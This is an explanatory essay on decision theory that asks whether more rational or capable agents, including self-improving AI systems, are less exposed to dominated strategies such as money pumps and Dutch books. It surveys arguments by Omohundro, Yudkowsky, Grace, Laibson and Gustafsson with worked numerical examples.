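# Does greater rationality reduce exposure to dominated strategies, and where does the reduction stop?

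## What a dominated strategy is and what exposure to one means

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. An observer can recognise that choosing a dominated strategy is a mistake without knowing how the world will turn out and, for the most part, without sharing the agent's tastes, so philosophers and economists have long used such choices as a test of rationality. An agent is exposed to dominated strategies if its preferences or beliefs would lead it to follow one if the occasion arose. Whether agents who reason better are less exposed, as seems natural to expect, depends on what "reason better" means and on which other strategies the agent could really have followed.

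### Options, states and dominance

An option is something an agent can do at a single point of choice. A strategy is a plan that specifies an option for every point of choice the agent might reach. When there is only one choice, a strategy is the same as an option. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result and that the agent can't control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates these terms with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker gives each outcome a number, called its utility: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but encumbered, and 0 for getting wet. We can add two options to this example. The walker could leave the umbrella at home and hire an identical one at the gate for a small fee, or take a broken umbrella that keeps off no rain. We assume that a soaked walker no longer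 minds the weight.

| Option | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take own umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |
| Hire one at the gate | 4 | 4 |
| Take a broken one | 0 | 5 |

Taking one's own umbrella strictly dominates hiring one, because it yields 5 rather than 4 whether or not it rains. It only weakly dominates taking the broken one, because it does better in the rain and equally well in dry weather. Neither taking the umbrella nor leaving it at home dominates the other, so the walker's choice depends on how likely rain is.

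The usual way to account for that likelihood is to calculate expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice. Leaving it becomes better if the chance of rain falls below one half, but hiring is not the best choice at any probability.

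Utility here measures preference and need not stand for pleasure or money. The best choice can depend on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the walker's utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Dominance depends only on which outcome is better in each state, so changing the numbers without changing their order does not affect it.

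The same definitions carry over to games, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, each player's outcome depends on the choices of the others as well. Those choices then take the place of the weather. (Games bring a complication of their own: in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both avoid a dominated strategy end up worse off than two who both follow it.)

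### Money pumps

An agent's preferences are coherent if some assignment of utilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates incoherent preferences with an example that goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and she will pay a $50 taxi fare each time to reach the city she prefers. Starting in Berkeley, she rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. She has spent $150 to end up where she began, and she may be ready to repeat the trip.

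Her trip is a mistake even though no utilities fit her preferences. San Francisco would need a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose. But she ends up in the same city whether she makes the trip or stays put, so her ranking of cities doesn't affect the comparison. The only difference is that the trip costs her $150, and the example only has to assume that she would rather have the money.

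*There are no coherence theorems* defines a strategy as dominated if it is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has three fewer apples and the same number of oranges, so she is worse off however she values oranges against apples.

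A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it could have kept. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey, and dates the name to 1965. The agent can lose any good, not just money, including time wasted in a taxi.

Ordinary people can have circular preferences. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each pair for health reasons. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Each preference is reasonable enough on its own, but together they form a circle.

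### Dutch books

Beliefs can expose an agent in much the same way. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed to measure it by the odds at which a person would bet. By this measure, someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and will sell such a ticket for 60 cents or more. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, which require that every credence is between 0 and 1, that a logical truth gets 1, and that the credence that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of the credences in each.

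*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a person who assigns a probability of 60 per cent to heads and 70 per cent to tails. Dollar tickets can illustrate the problem with these probabilities.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the heads ticket for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Buy the tails ticket for $0.70 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Buy both | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
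| Buy neither | $0 | $0 |

Each ticket is fairly priced by the bettor's own credences. The heads ticket has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0, and the same calculation for the tails ticket also gives zero. But a bettor who buys both pays $1.30 for tickets that together return exactly $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair or better by the agent's credences but together guarantee a loss. The bottom two rows show that it is a case of strict dominance. Credences that sum to less than 1 also expose the bettor to a sure loss. If the bettor priced heads at 40 cents and tails at 50, a bookie would buy both tickets from the bettor for 90 cents and collect a dollar.

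The Dutch Book theorem generalises the example. Whenever a person's betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees such a loss. Without the converse, the theorem would give little reason to obey the axioms, since bettors who obey them might be just as vulnerable.

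### Exposure and realised loss

Exposure describes what an agent would do in certain situations, so a person can have incoherent preferences without losing money. The traveller's preferences cost her nothing on a day when the taxis are on strike, for example. Exposure leads to an actual loss only when several conditions are met together.

The agent must be disposed to accept the bets together, and its attitude to single bets doesn't always show whether it is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. He might be willing to stake $2 on either of two gambles but refuse to stake $4 on both, so a bookie who needs him to accept both will fail. An opportunity must also arise. The agent can decline to bet unless it is in a contrived situation where it has to post prices and take whatever bets follow.

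Exposure usually leads to loss only if there is also an exploiter who offers the necessary trades or bets. The exploiter has to find the right combination and want to use it. In the coin example, a bookie who bought both tickets from the bettor for $1.30 in total would give the bettor a sure gain of 30 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book", and incoherent credences allow for one as readily as for a Dutch book. Sometimes the exploiter can't find the right combination either, because constructing it would require knowing a very complicated logical truth. If the agent cannot refuse and the exploiter is competent and seeks a profit, exposure almost guarantees a loss. The taxi example needs no exploiter, since the drivers know nothing of the traveller's preferences and charge her the ordinary fare.

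An agent can also lose money without being exposed. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a coin lands heads loses money if it lands tails, but has not followed a dominated strategy, because the ticket would have made a profit on heads. An agent's losses are therefore a poor measure of its exposure, since a badly incoherent agent may still be rich and lucky.

Philosophers mostly care about exposure as evidence of irrationality. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates two steps in the classic reasoning, that circular preferences leave an agent open to exploitation and that an agent open to exploitation cannot be rational. Both steps are in dispute. An agent with good reason to think it will never meet a clever bookie might fairly ask why a merely possible loss should oblige it to change its mind. That objection is about whether the agent deserves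 blame for being open to dominated strategies, and it doesn't change how open the agent is.

### What "more rational" can mean

The claim that more rational agents are less exposed runs together at least four kinds of improvement.

An agent may become more coherent, so that its preferences come closer to fitting a utility function and its credences come closer to obeying the probability axioms. Theorists have devised numerical measures of how far credences fall short of those axioms. The agent may get more computation and use it to work out consequences of what it already believes. It may look further ahead, taking into account the offers it will face later and the choices it will make then. Or it may have better information about the world.

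A card player who loses to an opponent who can see her hand has not shown that she reasons badly. Gustafsson therefore requires that in a convincing money pump the agent know the whole set-up in advance and the exploiter use no knowledge the agent lacks. *There are no coherence theorems* extends the point to reasoning ability. If an agent follows a dominated strategy because it did not know which trades were coming, or could not think them through, its preferences need not be at fault.

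Some of these improvements overlap, since looking ahead takes computation. But an agent can have one without another, as the traveller shows. Suppose she keeps her circular preferences but learns the full schedule in advance: one offer of a ride in each city, in the order above. She reasons backwards from the last offer, which is called backward induction. If she reaches San Jose, she will pay to go on to Berkeley, because she prefers Berkeley. Accepting the ride out of San Francisco would therefore leave her in Berkeley with two more fares paid. She would rather stay in San Francisco, so she will turn that ride down. This means the ride out of Berkeley takes her to San Francisco and she stays there, which is worth $50 to her, so she accepts it. She finishes $50 poorer in a city she prefers to her starting point, and has not followed a dominated strategy.

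Better foresight has made the traveller safe against this schedule of offers, but her preferences still form a circle, which is the source of her exposure. Gustafsson constructs a different schedule that exploits even a traveller who foresees every offer.

### Available to whom

A strategy is dominated only relative to a set of available strategies, and that set differs between agents. An ideal agent knows every logical truth and can compute without limit and without using up resources. A bounded agent has limited computation, or uses up resources when it computes, so its feasible set, meaning the strategies it can actually carry out under these constraints, is smaller.

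The difference can change the verdict on the same act. Suppose an agent must post a price for a ticket worth $1 if a certain mathematical sentence is true. The agent knows the sentence is either logically true or logically false but has no idea which. A bookie who does know will buy or sell at the posted price, whichever is profitable, and the agent cannot refuse.

| Strategy | Sentence is a logical truth | Sentence is a logical falsehood |
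|---|---|---|
| Post a price of $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Post a price of $1 | $0 | −$1 |
| Post a price of $0 | −$1 | $0 |
| Work out the answer, then post it | $0 | $0 |

An ideal agent can choose the bottom row without effort, and that row strictly dominates posting 50 cents. (Strictly speaking, an ideal agent faces only one of the two columns, because it already knows which is real.) A bounded agent that cannot work out the answer can choose only among the other three rows, none of which dominates another. A price of 50 cents guarantees a loss and is incoherent, because the axioms require 1 for a logical truth and 0 for a falsehood. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books describes middling confidence as more reasonable here than full confidence without any grounds.

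An agent between these two can work out the answer, but only with effort. If that effort is equivalent to losing 10 cents, the bottom row becomes −$0.10 in both columns, and thinking still strictly dominates posting 50 cents. If it is equivalent to losing 60 cents, posting the incoherent price strictly dominates thinking. Theorists of bounded optimality study this kind of trade-off.

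## The argument that more capable agents avoid dominated strategies

Much of the recent debate about whether better reasoners follow fewer dominated strategies grew out of an argument about artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would want to be rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in the Arbital article about the traveller and her taxis, and drew a more cautious conclusion. Both were predicting how very capable agents will behave, so their argument doesn't depend on whether an incoherent agent deserves blame.

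### Omohundro's argument from losses

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and later theorists derived expected utility maximisation from axioms, conditions that they thought any rational agent's preferences would meet. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, considered this a weak basis for prediction, because an AI system that developed in some complicated way need not obey the axioms. He therefore asked what an agent would lose by violating them. Every action uses space, time, matter or usable energy, and having more of these helps with almost any goal. Omohundro called a disposition a "vulnerability" if it uses up these resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. Examples include circular preferences and a willingness to accept a Dutch book. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser.

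Natural selection removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually occur. Omohundro's favourite example of a vulnerability, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. Omohundro points out that markets have the same limit, because competitors put pressure only on the mistakes they are currently exploiting.

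On this account, evolution and markets act on vulnerabilities only after they have caused losses. A system that can examine and rewrite itself could go further. It would look for every possible vulnerability, including ones that nobody had yet exploited, and fix those that did not require too many resources.

### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky's argument does not require the agent to examine itself. It relies on optimisation in general, meaning any process that changes an agent so that it does better by some standard. Training, deliberate design, natural selection and the agent's own revisions all count. The argument has four steps:

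1. An incoherent agent is disposed to follow dominated strategies.
2. Dominated behaviour produces plain losses, which the agent, its programmers or a training procedure can register without any theory of rationality.
3. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour where a better alternative is cheap to compute.
4. If a human can predict an incoherence in advance, finding it must be cheap, so a highly optimised agent could have found it and removed it too.

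It follows that humans will not be able to predict any specific, large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent.

Arbital also supports the first step with a case that involves risk, a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by ten.

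Suppose a person with these preferences holds gamble A, a 10 per cent chance of $1 million, and can pay a penny to switch to gamble B, a 9 per cent chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice will decide the result, and either gamble can pay only if the first die shows a 9. The person pays to switch to B. If the first die shows a 9, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to switch back.

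| Strategy | First die is not 9 | First die is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Pay to switch to B, then pay to switch back | −$0.01 | $999,999.98 |

Leaving the switch alone is better in both columns, so the person has followed a strictly dominated strategy. Not everyone agrees that every kind of incoherence leads to a loss like this, and *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows this.

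The second step requires very little of the agent. Even an agent with a jumble of shifting desires may notice that it has spent $150 on taxis, and a programmer watching the rides would want to stop them. Either can object to the wasted money without judging the rides irrational.

### Coherent to whom

The third and fourth steps limit the conclusion to incoherence that is easy to find, because no bounded agent can be perfectly coherent. Arbital gives the example of an agent that estimates how likely a mathematical claim is to be a theorem. Suppose it answers 30 per cent, and someone then asks how likely it is that the claim and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma is a useful step towards a proof, so thinking about it makes the agent more confident, and it answers 50 per cent. Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, so the two answers are incoherent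 when compared, even though the agent did not hold both at the same moment.

Yudkowsky considers two ways to rescue the claim that optimised agents will appear coherent. The first is that such agents may strictly obey some bounded version of probability theory, so far as humans can check. He finds this plausible but admits that the theory is largely missing. The second is the weaker claim that humans can't predict specific violations in advance, and he thinks any practical conclusion should rest on it.

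This makes coherence relative to an observer. A club chess player can't predict which mistakes a grandmaster will make, yet a chess program may find several in the same game. Similarly, an agent could appear coherent to every human and still be exploited by one with more computing power. If Yudkowsky is right, greater capability protects an agent against weaker exploiters, but his argument doesn't show that it protects against stronger ones.

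He also names several ways in which even this limited conclusion could fail. Some predictable incoherence might never make the agent worse off, so removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. This would not weaken the claim about exposure, because such incoherence would not lead to dominated behaviour. A particular training process might fail to remove one form of incoherence, and the agent it produced might leave it in place. Or a designer might build a powerful system without general optimisation, by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware and preventing the system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky elsewhere put the probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation at 75 per cent, which leaves room for exceptions.

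There might also be a better way to make decisions than expected utility maximisation, one that breaks the usual axioms without leading agents into dominated strategies. Yudkowsky knows of no serious candidate, but he doesn't think humans have been around long enough to rule one out. He advises AI developers not to let a system's safety depend on its coherence.

The argument is still current. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents to behave like utility maximisers. But it calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, because updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible courses of events is exponentially large. Another reason, unrelated to exploitation, that it gives for expecting such behaviour is that developers now train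 AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores each action with a numerical reward and so supplies an explicit objective from the start.

### Three routes to coherence

An incentive to be coherent has no effect unless something responds to it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways this could happen. The agent might change its own preferences to make them coherent, the people or selection processes that produce agents might favour coherent ones, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

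Her example of the first is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without the morning classes that were the reason for upgrading. If the program wants its user to have money, it has a reason to change the policy that led to these choices.

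AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which is difficult if it lies in a logical relation among all of its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth attending to. The agent must be able to change its preferences. Finally, the prospect of loss must push it towards coherence, which may not happen, since the traveller could reason that each ride was worth its fare and so the whole trip must have been worth $150. If any of these conditions fails, the incentive has no effect, and the article concedes that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

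Self-reform can also look like a bad deal to the agent considering it. To stop going in circles, the traveller must give up one of her three preferences. Suppose she changes her preferences so that she prefers San Jose to Berkeley. She will then pay $50 to get from Berkeley to San Jose, which by her present preferences is paying to end up somewhere worse. She has to weigh such payments against the money she would save by no longer travelling in circles.

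Salib (2026) raises a more general doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that a capable AI would have reasons to fear its own improved successors, similar to those humans have to fear AI systems more capable than themselves. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, whereas Omohundro had called it "in some sense a force of nature". But Salib's argument is about gains in capability. An agent could remove circular preferences without becoming much more powerful, so the argument gives it less reason to avoid this change.

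The second route is through the agent's makers, who can notice losses that the agent ignores. But AI Impacts points out that makers mainly want the agent's preferences to match their own, which will make the agent only as coherent as they are. They may even want to change an agent that is already coherent. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and an AI that buys one for $15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences are odd but consistent, yet the owner and the AI together have done worse than they could have.

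Humans are some evidence that these pressures can be weak. Grace notes that people still choose inconsistently in the Allais problem, after hundreds of thousands of years in which greater coherence would presumably have been an advantage. She doesn't think this settles what will happen to AI, because the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is to reform, and software may be easier to change than a brain.

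### Why unexploitable agents need not maximise expected utility

Even strong pressure against exploitation might not produce an expected utility maximiser. The standard theorem used to connect the two relies on four axioms. Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

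An agent that cannot be exploited must maximise expected utility only if violating any of these axioms could expose it to a sure loss. Nobody has found a money pump against violations of continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent, one in a million or smaller still. This may be foolish, but it is not a dominated strategy, because each penny reduces the risk, and the agent is better off for having paid in the state where the disaster would otherwise have happened. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome would behave like this, so it is a counterexample to Omohundro's claim that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility.

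Optimisation would also probably not remove every vulnerability. Immunity to money pumps protects an agent less than it seems to, because most real exploitation works in other ways. A fraudster supplies false information, an investor knows more about the stock market than the other party to a trade, and a government threatens force. All of these work even against a perfectly coherent victim, so an exploiter who can't use a money pump may try another method.

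Immunity to dominated strategies also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making preferences coherent could have gone into understanding the stock market. And choosing the option with the highest expected utility is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. This is a problem even if the agent only needs to behave as if it were doing the calculation, since always behaving that way would in effect solve the intractable problem. A coarser description makes the calculation manageable but leaves out details that may matter.

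Company boards suggest that exploitable agents can do well under heavy competition. Suppose a board of three has to choose between plans X, Y and Z, and its members rank them as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each member is coherent, but the board will vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z and for Z over X, the same circle as the traveller's. Boards still vote by majority. Either such circles rarely cost companies much, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the cost.

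Greater intelligence might even increase exposure to dominated strategies. Many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans break. Humans may do worse because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent and more trouble noticing when they conflict. The comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against assuming that coherence rises automatically with capability.

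A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Optimisation will tend to make agents less exploitable, especially in situations that are likely to arise and where exploitation is a serious risk. For an AI that deals mainly with people, that would mean protection against the money pumps that people can think of, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

### Can behaviour be incoherent?

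The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the argument makes no predictions, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace, who describes the objection in order to answer it, illustrates it with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. If the creature assigns a utility of 1 to making exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else, it maximises expected utility perfectly. Similarly, an airline hasn't money-pumped a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because the passenger wanted to spend time in Paris.

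The same problem arises for the traveller. Her round trip is a dominated strategy only if the outcomes include nothing but which city she is in and how much money she has. If she also enjoys the ride, her $150 paid for that enjoyment. The expected utility theorems don't determine which description to use, because they concern an agent's preferences among hypothetical options at a single time. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what an observer sees an agent do over time, so it needs a definition of coherence that applies to sequences of actions.

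There are two obvious ways to define what an agent has preferences over, and both have difficulties. If the agent has preferences among states of the world at a moment, the taxi trip looks incoherent, but this also excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads in each of the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether that has happened. Strictly speaking, the traveller also never returns to the same state, since she arrives back in Berkeley slightly older and with memories of the trip. If the agent instead has preferences among whole histories of the world, the book is a legitimate goal, but so is going round in circles, and no observed behaviour counts as incoherent. Allowing the agent to have any beliefs makes incoherence even harder to identify, because a strange enough belief can justify any action.

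Grace replies that an argument can change what we should expect without making anything impossible. She adds that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but we'd expect the second to move once its couple agrees. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change even if some contrived utility function fits everything it has done so far. This reply depends on agents having preferences distinct from their behaviour, and Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what those would be.

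Another reply is to describe outcomes only by features that some optimisation process might select for. Markets and training procedures are unlikely to select for one random pattern of twitching over another, so the two patterns count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank the creature's own pattern above the other. The prediction then rules out some behaviour. Shah responds that it does so only by relying on facts about which goals people and training processes favour, and that if we know those facts, coherence theorems add little.

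That response somewhat weakens the case for using coherence to predict an agent's goals, but it weakens the claim about exposure less. Once we specify what an agent cares about, some strategies are dominated and others aren't, so we can ask whether a more capable agent follows fewer dominated ones.

### Markets that protect incoherent traders

Grace's third route is competition. Omohundro thought that competitors would target an agent's irrationalities and take its money. Economists have long made similar arguments, and Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two versions. One is that incoherent consumers go bankrupt and so play no important part in the economy. The other is that people rarely make trades that impoverish them, so the preferences that lead to such trades must also be rare.

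Both versions leave out competition among the exploiters. Laibson imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save his life and values one at $10 million. In a competitive market he pays the same price as everyone else, so the mistake costs him nothing. It becomes expensive if he believes that only the apples from one farm will save him, because the farmer can then charge as much as the buyer is willing to pay.

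Laibson illustrates the effect with a consumer who gives extra weight to the present. He has 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. On day one he values consuming c₁, c₂ and c₃ on the three days at ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃). On day two he values what remains at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so he weights day two twice as heavily as day three. On day one he wrongly believes that he will keep weighting days two and three equally.

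| | One monopolist offers trades | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist first offers to even out the consumer's consumption across days two and three, and charges the most the consumer will pay. On day two the consumer wants more for that day, and the monopolist again charges the most he will pay. The consumer ends with less on every day than he started with, which is a sure loss. When traders compete, they bid the price down until none of them profits from him, and he changes his mind and ends with what he started with.

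Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this result. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what he started with. The proof allows consumers any beliefs about their own future behaviour but requires their preferences to be time-separable, meaning each period's consumption contributes separately to utility. Circular preferences like the traveller's are a different kind of incoherence.

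In an earlier version, *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that sure losses become possible again when trading is costly, but only for agents who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

The theorem weakens the argument from competition in two ways. If incoherent traders lose nothing, competition neither pushes them to change nor drives them out of business. And observing no sure losses doesn't show that traders are coherent, because coherent and incoherent consumers can both avoid Dutch books, although their consumption differs in other ways.

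Trade can be bad for the consumer even when it causes no sure loss. In Laibson's second example, the consumer correctly foresees his own behaviour and starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days. Competitive trading leaves him with 3, 2 and 1. This is not a Dutch book, because he has more on day one. But on each of the three days he would prefer his original endowment to what he ends up with, so never trading dominates his strategy if we judge it by his preferences on all three days.

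Competition doesn't always teach people to avoid mistakes, either. Laibson describes banks that offer cheap accounts and make their money from extra fees that naive customers don't anticipate. A rival with honest prices gains nothing by explaining the fees to those customers, because they would then do better to stay with their bank, avoid the fees and keep the cheap account. These customers lack information and may be perfectly coherent, so the example isn't about incoherence, but it does show that a competitive market can leave a costly and easily corrected mistake in place. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka examine deception in competitive markets in a volume on consumer protection from Sweden's competition authority, Konkurrensverket (2012).

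### Dominated strategies that survive selection

Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that biological and cultural selection can fail to eliminate a strictly dominated strategy, even though such a strategy always earns less than some alternative. They studied large populations whose members play a game repeatedly and sometimes switch to strategies that are doing better. They proved that every switching rule that meets four mild conditions fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some games.

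The conditions are that small changes in the situation change the rate of switching only slightly, that strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread, that the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium (where nobody could gain by switching), and that some players adopt an unused strategy if it becomes the best available.

A variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how a dominated strategy can survive. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. A fourth strategy, Blunt Scissors, wins and loses exactly as Scissors does but always earns 0.1 less, so Scissors strictly dominates it. If 80 per cent of the population plays Paper and 20 per cent plays Rock, Paper earns 0.2 on average, while Scissors would earn 0.4 and Blunt Scissors 0.3. A Paper player who tries Blunt Scissors is better off, so both kinds of scissors spread. Rock then becomes the better choice, followed by Paper, and the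 population keeps cycling. Each time Paper becomes common, Blunt Scissors gains new players before selection has removed it.

In Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations, dominated strategies persisted at substantial frequencies even when they were more than slightly worse. Some rules, such as the replicator dynamic, do eliminate strictly dominated strategies. Under that dynamic, strategies spread in proportion to how far their payoffs exceed the average. But slight changes to such a rule can allow dominated strategies to survive.

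The players in these models switch to whatever strategy seems better than their current one. None of them compares Scissors with Blunt Scissors directly, though doing so would be enough to rule out Blunt Scissors permanently.

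## How looking ahead changes exposure, and whether expected utility is required

The players in those population models never plan. An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid many dominated strategies without changing its preferences, as the traveller did when she stopped in San Francisco. But foresight can also lead an agent into losses that a less far-sighted agent would avoid. The result depends on how the agent uses its predictions about itself.

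### Three ways of choosing over time

A naive agent picks whichever plan looks best at the moment and starts on it without asking whether it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction and considers only plans it expects to carry out. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else.

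The three differ in Arbital's Allais example, where a person can pay a penny to switch from gamble A to gamble B, and another penny to switch back if the first die shows a 9. If she stays with B after a 9, she wins $5 million unless the second die shows a 0, in which case she wins nothing.

| Plan | First die is not 9 | 9, then 0 | 9, then 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
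| Switch to B and stay there | −$0.01 | −$0.01 | $4,999,999.99 |
| Switch to B, then back after a 9 | −$0.01 | $999,999.98 | $999,999.98 |

If she is naive, she pays the first penny intending to stay with B, then changes her mind after a 9 and pays again. This is the dominated plan in the bottom row.

If she is sophisticated, she sees at the start that she would switch back after a 9. Paying the first penny would therefore put her in the bottom row, so she leaves the switch at A and loses nothing. If she is resolute, she pays the first penny and then refuses to switch back, although by then she would prefer the certain million. She ends up in the middle row, which no other row dominates.

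Her preferences are the same in all three cases, yet she follows a dominated strategy only if she is naive.

### Paying to avoid a temptation

Whether the sophisticated person avoids dominated strategies depends on which offers she gets. At the start, she would most like to switch to B and stay there, but she can't trust herself to do it. Suppose someone offers, for a dollar, to lock the switch once she has moved it to B. A locked switch gives her a 9 per cent chance of $5 million, which she prefers to gamble A by much more than a dollar. Because she foresees that she wouldn't leave an unlocked switch at B, she pays. Her strategy is strictly dominated, since she would have been a dollar better off in every column if she had switched to B and left the switch alone.

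Gustafsson turns this into a money pump. The person starts with the switch at B, and an exploiter offers to go away for a small payment. If she refuses and the first die shows a 9, he will offer to move the switch to A for free. She knows she would accept, which would turn her gamble into A. She would rather pay a little and keep B, so she pays to avoid an offer she could have turned down.

A naive person does better here. She refuses to pay, because she intends to keep B, and after a 9 she lets the exploiter move the switch to A. Abandoning her plan costs her nothing, and she gets a certain million when B might have paid nothing. No other plan dominates what she did. So foresight protects this person in Arbital's example but leads her into a dominated strategy in Gustafsson's.

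Gustafsson argues that only the sophisticated person's own preferences prevented her from keeping B for nothing. This is a reply to the objection that the option was never available to her, since she could not make her later self refuse. More computation would have helped the bounded agent that had to price a mathematical sentence, but it would not help her, because she has already calculated everything correctly.

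The original Allais problem uses different gambles, and Gustafsson needs a more elaborate scheme for it. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (L1) to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (L2). But they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million (L4) to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million (L3).

Suppose a coin toss will give such a person L3 if it lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $2. She would accept either offer. But before the toss, her overall chances are the same with or without the swaps: 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. Her $2 would change only which lottery she gets on heads and which on tails. If she foresees that she would accept, she will pay the exploiter $1 before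 the toss not to make the offer, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

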